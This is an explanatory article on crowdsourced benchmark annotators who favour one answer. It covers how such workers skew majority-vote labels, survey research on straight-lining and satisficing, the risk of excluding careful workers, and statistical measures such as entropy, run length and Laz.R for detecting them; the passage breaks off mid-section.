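# One-sided annotators in crowdsourced benchmarks: detecting and excluding workers who give the same answer regardless of the question

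## What is a one-sided annotator?

A one-sided annotator is a paid worker who labels data and chooses one option, or one side of the answer scale, far more often than the items warrant. The problem arises in crowdsourcing, which means splitting a large job into small tasks and paying many strangers on the internet to do them. Researchers often use crowdsourcing to get the correct answers for benchmarks, the standard tests on which they compare AI systems. When a worker answers "yes" to nearly everything, the answers may have little to do with the questions, so many researchers discard that worker's labels. Whether they should depends on why the worker favors one answer, which researchers can't determine just by counting the answers.

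### How a crowd labels a benchmark

The builders of a benchmark start with a pool of items, each of which is one thing to judge, such as a photograph or a search query paired with a web page. They write a question with a fixed set of answers and post the items on a marketplace, where workers earn a small sum for each task. For two decades the best-known marketplace was Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, its tasks often paid a few cents each, and Amazon put the workforce at more than 500,000. Customers could reject finished work and refuse to pay for it, according to a former worker's account in the In These Times article *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*. Amazon closed the service on September 30, 2026, but the labels its workers produced remain in many datasets.

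A single worker's answer is not very reliable, so benchmark builders usually give each item to several workers and take the answer most of them chose, which is called majority vote. Suppose three workers each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which happens with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, or about 90%.

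If one of the three is replaced by a worker who always answers "yes", the majority is right 96% of the time on items whose true answer is yes, because it fails only when both careful workers err. On items whose true answer is no, both careful workers have to be right, and accuracy drops to 64%. A worker who flipped a coin instead would leave the majority right 80% of the time on both kinds of item. If yes and no items are equally common, the yes-sayer and the coin-flipper cause the same number of wrong majority answers on average, but the yes-sayer's fall mostly on the "no" items. Several such workers on the same item make the problem worse. Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff point out in *How Much Spam Can You Take?* that workers who repeat the same label tend to agree with one another, so they can outvote the careful ones.

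Builders can also check workers more directly with gold questions, which have known answers. They hide these among the ordinary items and remove workers who miss too many. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) used hidden test questions for at least a fifth of each annotator's judgments. Gold questions can also serve as a qualification test that workers must pass before starting the main task.

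The base rate of an option is the share of items for which it is the correct label. If "yes" is correct for 72% of the items, a worker who always answers "yes" without reading will be right 72% of the time. But a worker who answers every item correctly will also say "yes" 72% of the time, so builders should expect good workers to lean somewhat toward "yes".

### What a wrong label does to a test

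The simplest benchmark score is the share of items on which a system's answer matches the label. If a label is wrong, a system gets credit for repeating the annotators' mistake but not for answering correctly.

Label errors can greatly affect measured performance. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used a group of language models to relabel 160 items from each of four datasets whose labels record whether one text is factually consistent with another. Two of the researchers then examined every item on which the models and the original label disagreed. The share of wrong labels ranged from 6% to 21% across the datasets. On the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. In a ranking of nine models by how well they separated consistent from inconsistent texts, GPT-4 moved from third to first, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers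 had trained on data from the same four datasets, fell from second to eighth. The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain because the procedure could not catch errors that the models shared with the original annotators.

Wrong labels do not always change how models rank, and they do not all come from careless annotators. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets, but correcting the errors in the two image datasets it examined closely did not change the models' ranking. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) attributes error rates above 20% more to defective instructions than to negligence.

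One-sided workers are therefore only one possible source of error. They differ from the others in that their errors all lean the same way. Workers who answer at random make every system look somewhat worse, whereas a crowd that leans toward "yes" favors any system that also leans toward "yes".

### The patterns, and what they are not

One-sidedness takes different forms depending on the available answers. On yes/no questions, a one-sided worker always or almost always answers "yes". Toledo and colleagues asked their annotators whether they would recommend an argument to a friend who was preparing a speech. They wrote that an annotator who always answers "yes" "should obviously be ignored", and they discarded the judgments of anyone who answered "yes" to 80% or more of the questions. When a task shows two items side by side and asks which is better, some workers keep choosing the one on the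 left. Researchers call this kind of preference position bias.

When a task has more than two options, a worker may favour one without choosing it every time. Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, call such workers primary-choice spammers. Vuurens and colleagues had 33 workers rate the relevance of web pages to search queries on a five-point scale, and classed three of them (9%) as "uniform spammers". These three mostly repeated two labels and rarely switched between them.

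If the options form a scale, say from a firm yes to a firm no, some people mostly use the ends and others mostly use the middle. Either habit can be a response style, meaning a stable personal way of using scales, and somebody with a strong response style may still be reading every question.

Straight-lining, giving the same answer to a long run of questions, is the extreme case of one-sidedness. It is the pattern that most readily suggests careless responding, or answering without regard to the question's content. But careless workers don't always favor one answer. A worker who clicks at random will choose each option about equally often, and so will one who cycles through A, B, C and D. Careless labels are called fixed spam if they are always the same and random spam if the worker picks them at random.

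Vuurens and colleagues found more random spammers than uniform spammers, who repeat one label, among their 33 workers. They classed 21% as random spammers, whose answers were correct 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five labels. The uniform spammers were correct 35% of the time, probably because a repeated label is often right when that label is common. A further 9% of workers seemed to answer a few questions properly and guess at the rest. These percentages are rough because the sample was small, but they show that checking only for workers who favor one label could miss most of the careless ones.

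A one-sided annotator differs from a saboteur, who wants the labels to be wrong and has to read the items to make sure they are. If a saboteur answered every yes/no question wrongly, the benchmark's builders could recover the correct labels by reversing the answers. They can't do this with a worker who always says "yes", because those answers don't depend on the question. One-sided annotators usually appear to be motivated by money rather than malice. Eickhoff and de Vries (2012), in *Increasing cheat robustness of crowdsourcing tasks*, describe a significant share of workers who want to produce quick, generic answers to earn more for their time, and Ba and colleagues give the same explanation. This strategy makes sense for workers who are paid by the task and don't expect to be caught.

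These categories don't have clear boundaries. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) notes that any definition of "spammer" covers some annotators and leaves out others. A narrow definition misses careless workers, while a broad one leads to false exclusion, the removal of someone who was answering carefully.

### Nine excluded workers

*SESSIONINTENTBENCH* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for shopping assistants, describes such a decision in unusual detail. It tests whether language models can work out what online shoppers want from the products they look at during one visit. The team took real browsing sessions from Amazon, had the language model GPT-4o-mini guess the shopper's intention at each step, and hired Mechanical Turk workers to judge a sample of those guesses.

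Each worker saw a list of products, imagined being the customer, and answered four questions:

- Given a stated intention, how likely would you be to buy a particular product?
- Given that you care about a particular feature, how likely would you be to buy it?
- Does a written comparison of two products justify the change in what you want?
- Do you want to go on looking at similar products?

The first three questions used a four-point scale: A for "yes", B for "maybe yes", C for "maybe no" and D for "no". The fourth had only A, B and C. Yang and colleagues wrote examples to show models the format. In one, a customer who wants to use fewer household chemicals has looked at eco-friendly detergent and a bamboo dish brush, and the answer for a biodegradable dish soap is A. In another, a customer planning outdoor adventures has looked at hiking boots and a backpack, and the answer for a formal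 suit is D. Many real items were less clear. On the question about a valued feature, three workers split two to one on about two-thirds of the items, even with the four options merged into two sides, so a single vote often decided the label.

Yang and colleagues kept 11 of 300 candidate workers. The workers they removed included nine who "overwhelmingly favored the same option across many questions". The last column below is calculated from the tallies they published for each of the nine.

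| Worker | A (yes) | B (maybe yes) | C (maybe no) | D (no) | Most-used option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,201 | 719 | 893 | 31 | A, 66% |
| 2 | 3,402 | 1,208 | 437 | 1 | A, 67% |
| 3 | 106 | 5,540 | 1,950 | 48 | B, 72% |
| 4 | 633 | 186 | 135 | 18 | A, 65% |
| 5 | 2,113 | 173 | 610 | 28 | A, 72% |
| 6 | 287 | 32 | 49 | 0 | A, 78% |
| 7 | 919 | 221 | 196 | 24 | A, 68% |
| 8 | 466 | 129 | 140 | 5 | A, 63% |
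| 9 | 60 | 23 | 14 | 3 | A, 60% |

Worker 1 leaned heavily toward A, choosing it for 66% of 4,844 answers. The other 1,643 answers included 893 of "maybe no". Someone clicking the first option without looking would have had no reason to choose other options so often, except to avoid detection.

Worker 3 instead chose the two middle options for 98% of 7,644 answers (72% B and 26% C), and almost never gave a firm yes or no. This worker may have picked noncommittal answers because they seemed safe, or may have been a cautious person who found it hard to be sure what an imaginary shopper would buy.

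No worker in the table gave the same answer every time. The highest share for any one option was Worker 6's 78%, and Worker 9 was excluded with a share of 60% over just 100 answers. Yang and colleagues wrote that they excluded all nine workers because the pattern "suggests low engagement rather than a principled annotation strategy". That may well be true of some of them, but it is inferred from the tallies, which have two weaknesses as evidence.

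The counts appear to pool all four questions. Each questionnaire held one question of each kind, and every worker's total is divisible by four, as it would be if the counts came from whole questionnaires. If so, a quarter of each person's answers came from a question that did not offer D, which explains a little of the lean away from "no". In the finished benchmark, the label was on the "yes" side (A or B) for 62% of items on the first question, 46% on the second and 72% on the third, so a careful worker would also have leaned toward "yes" overall.

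The other weakness is that Yang and colleagues give no such tallies for the 11 workers they kept. Worker 1's 66% would look strange if those workers chose A on 35% of the questions, but would look like only a modestly stronger tendency to choose A if they chose it on 55%.

A fixed cut-off does not remove the difficulty. The 80% rule that Toledo and colleagues used for their yes/no question would exclude none of the nine workers if applied to each worker's most-used option. If A and B both count as "yes", it would exclude seven and keep Workers 3 and 5, at 74% and 78%. Whether a worker's answers are too lopsided also depends on how often each option is correct. Choosing A two-thirds of the time is poor work if A is correct for a third of the items, but a perfect worker would do the same if A were correct for two-thirds of them.

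## Does giving the same answer every time mean that a worker is not paying attention?

Survey researchers studied this question long before crowdsourced benchmarks existed. Their questionnaires often list several statements in a grid, with the same answer scale for each, and some people "straight-line", meaning they tick the same column all the way down. Many researchers treat these people as careless and delete their answers. Careless people do straight-line more than careful ones, but on some questions careful people do it very often too, so how much a constant answer proves depends heavily on the questions.

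### Doing just enough to answer

The usual explanation for careless straight-lining is satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, divides careful answering into four steps. A person interprets the question, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgment, and picks the option that fits the judgment. Someone who hurries through all four steps is weakly satisficing. In strong satisficing, the person skips the memory search and the judgment, and either picks whatever looks reasonable from the wording or chooses arbitrarily.

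A weak satisficer has read the question, so their answers still carry some information about it, while a strong satisficer's answers carry little or none. Both can end up one-sided, because several of the shortcuts Krosnick lists lead to the same option repeatedly. One is to take the first acceptable option. He reviewed studies in which people read the options for themselves, and when the order affected their answers, it always favored options near the start. Another shortcut is to agree with whatever the question asserts. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. A third is to give a "safe" answer, such as the midpoint of a scale.

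These shortcuts could explain the tallies of the nine workers whom Yang and colleagues excluded, because A was both the first option and the "yes" answer, and the middle options were the safe ones. But careful workers would also have tended to answer "yes".

Krosnick expects more satisficing when a task is hard, or when the person has less ability or motivation to do it well. Pay per task weakens the motivation. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), crowd workers received £6 for a batch of 20 dialogues that took about 40 minutes, or £9 an hour. A worker who clicked through the batch in 10 minutes would have earned £36 an hour if nobody noticed. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large dataset of people's preferences between AI responses, calls a focus on speed a common problem with crowdsourced annotation.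 It reports removing more than 350 annotators who had failed several quality checks.

Some dataset builders suspect inattention when a worker keeps giving the same answer, and they set a fixed cutoff for excluding such workers. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) gave each annotator 50 tasks and excluded anyone who gave identical responses on more than 80% of them, as part of a filter against "careless or inconsistent responses".

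### Speed and failed attention checks

If straight-liners are saving effort, they should also be fast. Zhang and Conrad tested this in *Speeding in Web Surveys* (2014) on 5,523 members of the LISS panel, a random sample of Dutch households drawn from the population register and surveyed online. They timed each person on 54 questions and counted an answer as speeding if it took less than 300 milliseconds per word of the question, roughly the time needed to read it. They then looked at eight grids near the end of the questionnaire.

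Speeders straight-lined more often than other respondents on every grid, but the gap varied widely. On a grid of eight statements about immigrants, 32.4% of the speeders and 0.9% of the others gave the same answer to every statement. On a grid about whether mothers should work full-time, part-time or not at all, the figures were 49.6% and 26.9%.

The wording of the two grids probably explains much of this. The grid about immigrants included one statement in favor of a society made up of different cultures and another that too many people of foreign origin lived in the Netherlands, so agreeing with both makes little sense. In the grid about mothers, respondents answered the same question for four stages of a child's life, and "part-time" at every stage is a coherent opinion. Speeders often straight-lined on both grids, while the others did so often only on the grid about mothers.

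Zhang and Conrad also identified people who sped unusually often in both halves of the questionnaire. These persistent speeders straight-lined on an average of 1.9 of the eight grids, compared with 1.0 for everyone else. They stress that this is only a correlation. People with settled opinions can answer quickly, and ticking one column may take less time than moving between several. But settled opinions are unlikely to explain why a third of the speeders gave the same answer to contradictory statements about immigrants.

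In the six experiments in *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, people who answered faster than a minimum time saw a message asking them to take their time and answer carefully. Compared with a control group that got no message, they sped less on later questions and straight-lined less. A request to slow down shouldn't change a sincere answer, so at least some of the straight-lining must have come from low effort.

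Straight-lining is more weakly linked to failing attention checks. Gummer, Bach and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between response probabilities and data quality in grid questions*, analyzed a German survey in which one row of a grid told people to select "rather disagree". About 15% of the 2,320 people analyzed chose something else. The correlation between straight-lining and failing the check was only 0.24. That figure may understate the link, because two yes/no measures can't correlate perfectly when one is much rarer than the other, and people straight-lined on only about 3% of the grids. But because straight-lining was so rare, most of the people who failed the check must have varied their answers on a typical grid.

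Leiner (2019), in *Too Fast, too Straight, too Weird*, created careless respondents on purpose. In one of his four studies, he asked some people to imagine that they had no interest in a questionnaire about stress and only wanted to enter the prize draw. He then tested how well various measures distinguished 368 of them from 438 people who had answered normally. Each measure's score was the chance that a randomly chosen careless person would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen careful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The length of a person's longest run of identical answers scored 0.61, while completion speed scored 0.96. In a study of employees, the scores were 0.57 and 0.95.

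Measures that allow for a few deviations from the straight line did better, at about 0.71 in both studies. In a third study, on political opinions, one of these measures detected about as many careless people as completion time did. People pretending to be careless may not behave quite like people who really are. Still, the results agree with what Vuurens and colleagues found among crowd workers, where careless people who varied their labels outnumbered those who repeated one.

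### When careful people give one answer

The evidence so far shows that carelessness can lead to straight-lining, but not that everyone who straight-lines is careless. Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, compare inferring carelessness from straight-lining to inferring a sleepless night from a poor test result. Lack of sleep does lower results, but so do other things. Their example of valid straight-lining is a teenager who has never been bullied and so should answer "never" to every question about bullying.

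They call straight-lining valid when two conditions hold: the person is motivated to read the questions carefully and answer them truthfully, and the person gives identical answers to a series of questions. Straight-lining that results from satisficing is invalid. To find out how common the valid kind might be, they built a model of a careful respondent. Each person has a true score on whatever the questions measure, such as satisfaction with life. On reading a question, the person forms a mental answer:

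mental answer = λ × true score + ε

λ is the question's validity, or how closely it tracks what it is supposed to measure. ε is a random error that differs from question to question and has standard deviation σ. The smaller σ is, the more reliable the question. The person then picks the option whose range contains the mental answer. Everyone in the model completes every step, so all the straight-lining in it is valid.

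Suppose a question has six options and the top one, "strongly agree", covers every mental answer above 1. If λ = 0.8 and σ = 0.7, a very satisfied person with a true score of 1.8 gives mental answers that average 1.44, and each has about a 74% chance of landing in the top range. The chance of five "strongly agree" answers in a row is about 21%. If σ falls to 0.5, random error pushes fewer answers out of the top range, and the chance rises to 35%. If λ also rises to 0.9, it reaches 57%. Better questions make this person more likely to straight-line because the answers reflect the same high satisfaction more consistently.

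Reuning and Plutzer ran the model on 1,000 simulated people at a time and repeated each simulation 500 times. They based the true scores on answers to five statements about life satisfaction in the Health and Retirement Survey, a large American survey of older people.

| Questions | λ | σ | Careful people who straight-lined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.28% |
| More valid | 0.9 | 0.7 | 10.96% |
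| More reliable | 0.8 | 0.5 | 11.44% |
| More valid and more reliable | 0.9 | 0.5 | 16.29% |
| Baseline, one question reversed | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.14% |
| Baseline, two questions reversed | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.07% |

The last two rows show the effect of reversing a question's wording so that a satisfied person has to disagree with it. A single reversed question cut straight-liners from about 73 per 1,000 people to fewer than two. A survey with such a question therefore gives much better reason to suspect anyone who still agrees with everything.

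In the real survey, which had no reversed questions, 16.4% of people straight-lined. Reuning and Plutzer note that this almost matches the 16.29% in their simulation with the best questions, and warn that a researcher who removed these people might be removing mainly careful ones. That reading seems too generous, because their baseline simulation, with settings chosen to resemble the real survey, produced 7.28%. On that comparison, careful people would account for a little under half of the real straight-liners, and satisficing could well explain many of the rest. Reuning and Plutzer also expect the real group to be a mixture.

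Reversing a question doesn't stop attentive people from choosing the neutral option every time, since someone with no view either way can sincerely answer "neither agree nor disagree" to a statement and to its opposite. Reuning and Plutzer reran the model with five options and with true scores centered on the neutral one. The share of careful people who chose the neutral option every time was 1.6% with baseline questions and 4.0% with the more valid and more reliable questions. Reversing one or two of those better questions left the figure at 4.0% while nearly eliminating every other kind of straight-lining. Bad questions can also lead people to choose the neutral option every time. When the researchers cut λ to 0.5 and kept σ at 0.5, mental answers bunched around the center and 6.9% of people did so.

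Questions about how often something happens are also difficult, because they are hard to reverse and many people's true answer is "never". In a simulation of questions about everyday discrimination, between 43% and 63% of careful people straight-lined, depending on how the researchers worded the options and how reliable they made the answers.

Removing careful straight-liners can also bias a survey's conclusions. Reuning and Plutzer used their simulated answers to estimate how much experiences of discrimination lower life satisfaction. Leaving out the straight-liners shrank the estimate by 13% with the baseline questions and by 24% with the best ones. Most of the people removed had chosen "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" throughout, so the remaining sample had too few of the happiest and unhappiest people. The simulation had no careless respondents, so removal could only do harm. In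 a real survey, it would also remove some noise. Reuning and Plutzer recommend checking how the results change without the straight-liners. If many estimates move toward zero, the discarded group probably contained a lot of careful people.

Simulated respondents behave as the model specifies, but real respondents also straight-line far more when a constant answer makes sense. Schonlau and Toepoel (2015), in *Straightlining in Web survey panels over time*, studied ten grids of questions that the LISS panel answered once a year for six or seven years. They judged that giving the same answer throughout was plausible on four of the grids and implausible on the other six. One of the four asked about belief in Adam and Eve, the Bible, the Koran and other religious matters, and a person with no religion could reasonably say "no" to all of them. One of the other six asked people to rate their confidence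 in 16 institutions, including the Dutch parliament and the United Nations, on an 11-point scale.

In the first year, between 14.5% and 46.2% of people straight-lined on the plausible grids (the paper's abstract gives the range as 15–40%), but fewer than 2% did on each of the implausible ones. These were largely the same people answering the same kind of survey, so a difference in general diligence can't explain the gap.

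The effect of education also supports this. University-educated people straight-lined less than people with secondary schooling on eight of the ten grids, but more on the two about religion. It is more likely that more of them had no religious beliefs to report than that they became careless only on this subject. Schonlau and Toepoel conclude that plausible straight-lining "is not evidence of poor data quality", though they admit it is hard to tell sincere cases from lazy ones.

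### How likely is it that a straight-liner is careless?

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, can put these findings together. Let c be the share of workers who are careless, s the share of careless workers who straight-line, and v the share of careful workers who straight-line. Then the probability that a straight-liner is careless is:

c × s / (c × s + (1 − c) × v)

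Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 workers are careless, and that 30% of the careless workers (30 people) and 16% of the careful ones (144 people) straight-line. Only 30 of the 174 straight-liners, or about 17%, would then be careless. Excluding all 174 would remove nearly five careful workers for each careless one.

If only 1% of careful workers straight-line, they add just 9 people to the 30, and the probability that a straight-liner is careless rises to 30/39, or about 77%. It rises because fewer careful workers give the same pattern of answers, while the careless workers behave as they did before. In both cases, the 70 careless workers who don't straight-line go undetected.

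The figures are invented but plausible. In Zhang and Conrad's study, 32.4% of the speeders and 0.9% of the others straight-lined on the immigrant grid. The 16% is close to what Reuning and Plutzer got for careful people answering good questions that were all worded in the same direction.

The result also depends on the share of all workers who are careless. If it were 30% instead of 10%, the two probabilities would be 45% and 93%. A share that high is conceivable in a crowd, given how many spammers Vuurens and colleagues found in their small sample.

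### From survey questions to benchmark items

In Reuning and Plutzer's model, a person straight-lines because all the questions measure the same thing about that person. Benchmark items are usually about unrelated facts that don't depend on the worker, such as whether each photograph in a set contains a dog. A mixed set of items is therefore rather like a grid with many reversed questions, because a careful worker has to keep changing answers to get them right.

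A careful worker will answer "yes" 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts if "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, the items come in random order, and the worker makes mistakes equally often in both directions. A constant answer is then much harder to justify than in most surveys. But if "yes" is correct for 95% of the items, a worker who makes no mistakes will still answer "yes" 20 times in a row 36% of the time. A run of identical answers is also weaker evidence of inattention if the benchmark's builders have grouped similar items together.

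Some benchmark tasks are closer to surveys because they ask for an opinion. When Toledo and colleagues asked whether annotators would recommend an argument to a friend, the answers depended partly on how demanding each annotator was. A generous reader might sincerely say "yes" to most arguments. An annotator might also sincerely repeat an answer to Yang and colleagues' questions about what an imaginary shopper would buy. The design of the form can also affect the answers, for example if one button is already selected when the page loads.

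Bayes' rule also applies to one-sided annotators who vary their answers, like the nine in Yang and colleagues' table. For them, v is the share of careful workers who would lean that far toward one answer, which is probably much larger than the share who would never vary their answer.

People who start a long annotation job carefully may become less careful as it goes on. In Schonlau and Toepoel's study, the share of people who straight-lined at least doubled over the years on most of the grids where straight-lining was implausible. On one set of questions about politics, the share rose from 1.1% to 4.0%. Survey fatigue is a natural explanation, and a crowd worker may answer thousands of items in far less time.

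Something similar seems to happen in labeling. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who judged the sentiment of tweets in successive batches. All three tended to give longer runs of the same label as the work went on, and the typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth. In a survey, that combination would suggest inattention. But the annotators spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about, so speed didn't show which labels were doubtful. They may have been getting tired or just more practiced, and three people are too few to tell which.

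A benchmark builder can get better evidence by adapting the reversed questions used in survey research. If a worker nearly always answers "yes", the builder can include a few gold questions whose answer is plainly "no". A careful worker with a generous standard should get nearly all of them right, while someone who clicks "yes" without reading will get them wrong.

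## How can one-sided answering be measured from a worker's own labels?

A benchmark builder can check any finished set of labels for one-sided answering, whereas gold questions have to be in place before the work starts. The usual measures are how often a worker chose each option, how many times in a row the worker chose the same option, how widely the answers spread along the scale, and how well one answer predicts the next. Which workers look suspicious often depends on the measure used.

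Suppose a worker gives these 16 answers on the four-point scale that Yang and colleagues used, from A for "yes" to D for "no":

A A A A A B A A C A A A B A D A

That makes twelve As, two Bs, one C and one D.

### Share and entropy

The simplest measure is the share of a worker's labels that are their most frequent option, here 12/16 or 75%. The documentation of *resp_nondifferentiation*, a function for the statistics program R, calls this share the "maximum identical rating". The measure doesn't account for how the worker used the other options.

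Entropy does. If pᵢ is the share of answers that went to option i, the entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An unused option adds nothing to the entropy. Entropy is 0 when a worker always gives the same answer and highest when the worker uses every option equally often. With four options, the maximum is 2 bits. In the example, entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.125 × 3 + 2 × 0.0625 × 4 = 1.19 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives about 2.3, so the answers are about as varied as if the worker had used 2.3 options equally often.

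Two of the nine workers whom Yang and colleagues excluded show how top share and entropy differ. Worker 1, who leaned toward A, has a top share of 66% and an entropy of 1.30 bits. Worker 3, who kept to the two middle options, has a top share of 72% and an entropy of 0.97 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit expected from tossing a coin between two options. The top shares are only six points apart, but the entropies differ more because Worker 3 hardly ever chose A or D.

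Neither number shows which option the worker preferred, and random clicking scores well on both. A worker who clicked at random on these questionnaires would have an entropy close to 2 bits and would seem the least one-sided in the crowd.

### Longest run and spread

The longest run of identical answers, called the longstring, is 5 in the example. Some researchers instead use the average run length, which is about 1.8 here (16 answers in nine runs).

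Longstring works well for straight-lining but may miss people who only lean toward an option. Yang and colleagues published totals but not the order of the answers, and the totals barely constrain the longest run. Worker 1's 3,201 As could have come in one block, or the 1,643 other answers could have split them into runs of no more than two. Worker 3's Bs could have come in runs of no more than three.

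A formula that Ba and colleagues used gives an idea of what to expect by chance. If a worker chooses an option with probability p on each of n items, independently each time, the longest run of that option will be roughly:

log₁/ₚ(n(1 − p))

For 80 yes/no items and p = 0.5, the formula gives an expected longest run of 5.3. Ba and colleagues rounded this up to 6, added about two standard deviations, and had the primary-choice spammers in their simulations give at least ten identical answers in a row. Ten would be a poor cutoff for datasets where one answer is correct more often or workers label many more items. If "yes" is correct for 72% of 80 items, the formula gives 9.5 for a worker who makes no mistakes. For 4,844 answers, the number Worker 1 gave, it gives 11 for someone who chooses an option half the time and 18 for someone who chooses it 66% of the time. A cutoff of ten would therefore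 flag most careful people who did a job of that length. A cutoff in the hundreds would catch real straight-lining but would probably miss both Worker 1 and Worker 3.

If the options form a scale, a builder can number them and compute the standard deviation of each worker's answers:

s = √(Σ(xⱼ − x̄)² / (n − 1))

Here xⱼ is the answer to item j and x̄ is the worker's average. With A = 1 and D = 4, the example gives 0.89. Survey researchers call this measure intra-individual response variability. It is also called inter-item standard deviation, according to the page for *careless* on CRAN, the main archive of R packages. Survey researchers usually treat a low value as suspicious. Worker 1 scores 0.81, while Worker 3 scores only 0.48 because B and C are next to each other on the scale.

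A high standard deviation can be suspicious too. *ADHD Characteristics Are Linked to Divergent Risk-Taking Behaviors*, a survey study that used the measure, notes that a high value may indicate random answering. Someone who alternates between A and D also gets the highest possible value. On yes/no questions, the standard deviation adds no information beyond the share of "yes" answers, since it depends only on that share.

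### Comparing the share with the base rate

None of these measures takes account of the correct answers. To do that, a builder can compare the worker's share of an option with its base rate, b, over n labels:

z = (share − b) / √(b(1 − b)/n)

If A is correct for half the items, the example gives z = (0.75 − 0.50)/0.125 = 2.0. A worker who chose A with probability one half each time would choose it 12 or more times out of 16 only 3.8% of the time. This is below the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, and researchers may want to exclude every worker whose result falls below that threshold.

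However, z depends on the number of labels as well as the size of the lean. With a base rate of 50%, a worker who says "yes" to 52% of 5,000 items has a z of 2.8. Chance would produce a z at least that high only about twice in a thousand tries, but a lean of two percentage points hardly matters. A worker who says "yes" to eight of ten items leans by 30 points but passes, because chance would produce a result at least that high 5.5% of the time.

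Worker 3 is a real case of the first kind. If the items resembled those in the finished benchmark, someone whose answers matched the final labels would have chosen A or B on 54% to 70% of all questions. The range is wide because Yang and colleagues merged B with C on the fourth question. Worker 3 chose A or B 74% of the time. Even compared with 70%, z is about 7.5, but the lean is only four points. A test of "yes" against "no" also can't detect that Worker 3 avoided A and D.

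Testing 300 careful workers at the 5% significance level would also fail about 15 of them by chance. It makes more sense to decide how large a lean would do harm, then check whether the data rule out a smaller one. For eight "yes" answers out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 94%, so the builder needs more labels from that worker. For 52% of 5,000, it runs from 51% to 53%, so the builder can keep the worker.

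The base rate is often uncertain because benchmark builders usually estimate it from majority votes, which include the one-sided workers' labels. Statistical models that estimate the true labels can reduce this problem.

Builders should also count each worker's positive answers separately for each kind of question. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, most of the final labels were positive on the first and third questions but negative on the second and fourth (on the fourth, only A counted as positive). Suppose a worker answered every questionnaire A, C, A, C without reading it, where A is positive and C is negative. Over all four questions, 50% of this worker's answers would be positive, close to the 54% in the finished labels, but separate counts would show 100%, 0%, 100% and 0%. The worker would also match the final positive or negative label 63% of the time, because each answer matches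 the more common label for its question.

### Patterns that are not constant

A worker who repeats A, C, A, C has a longest run of only one identical answer. To catch such patterns, a measure has to use the order of the answers. Biemann, Koch-Bayram and colleagues propose an index called Laz.R, short for "lazy respondents", in *Using Markov Chains to Detect Careless Responding in Survey Research*. It treats a person's answers as a first-order Markov chain, in which the probability of each answer depends only on the one before it.

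The calculation starts by counting how often each answer follows each other answer. Call the number of times j follows i nᵢⱼ. Dividing by the number of times anything follows i gives the transition probability pᵢⱼ. For N answers, the index is:

Laz.R = Σ pᵢⱼ nᵢⱼ / (N − 1)

This is the average probability that the worker's own transition table assigns to the answer that came next. In the example, 11 answers follow an A: seven As, two Bs, one C and one D. They contribute (7² + 2² + 1² + 1²)/11 = 5. An A follows both Bs, the C and the D, so these transitions contribute 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The average over the 15 transitions is 9/15 = 0.60.

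The table gives all five measures for the example and for five other invented workers, each with 16 answers.

| Answers | Top share | Entropy (bits) | Longest run | Standard deviation | Laz.R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 75% | 1.19 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| A A A A … | 100% | 0 | 16 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A D A D … | 50% | 1.00 | 1 | 1.55 | 1.00 |
| B C B C … | 50% | 1.00 | 1 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| A B C D C B A … | 31% | 1.95 | 1 | 1.03 | 0.68 |
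| C A D B B D A C D A B C A C D B | 25% | 2.00 | 2 | 1.15 | 0.43 |

Only Laz.R gives a high score to both workers who alternate. It also flags the worker who sweeps back and forth across the scale, whose answers look varied on every other measure. The last sequence has no obvious pattern and could come from a careful worker or one clicking at random. Biemann and colleagues found that Laz.R could not detect random answering in simulated data.

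Short sequences inflate the index. With four options, its theoretical minimum is 0.25, but the patternless sequence still scores 0.43 because a transition that happens only once or twice looks more predictable than it is. Biemann and colleagues recommend using at least 20 items.

A lopsided set of answers raises Laz.R even when their order contains no pattern. If each answer is independent of the one before, Laz.R is about Σpᵢ², the sum of the squared shares. That sum is 0.59 for the example, so nearly all of the example's Laz.R of 0.60 comes from the preference for A. The sum is only 0.50 for the worker who alternates between A and D, whose Laz.R is 1.00. A perfect worker on a set where 90% of the answers are "yes" would have a Laz.R of at least about 0.82. Comparing Laz.R with the sum of squared shares therefore helps to distinguish a pattern in the order of answers from a preference for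 one answer.

Longstring and Laz.R are also hard to interpret if the items are not in random order. Suppose a builder shows ten items whose answer is "yes" and then ten whose answer is "no". A worker who gets them all right has a longest run of 10 and a Laz.R of 0.91. If the correct answers alternate, the same worker has a Laz.R of 1.00 and looks like someone alternating answers carelessly. Builders can avoid this by shuffling the items separately for each worker and recording the order each worker saw. Shuffling does not affect the other measures in the table, which ignore order.

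Ba and colleagues also use Markov chains, but they compare each worker with three ideal spammers. For yes/no questions, these are:

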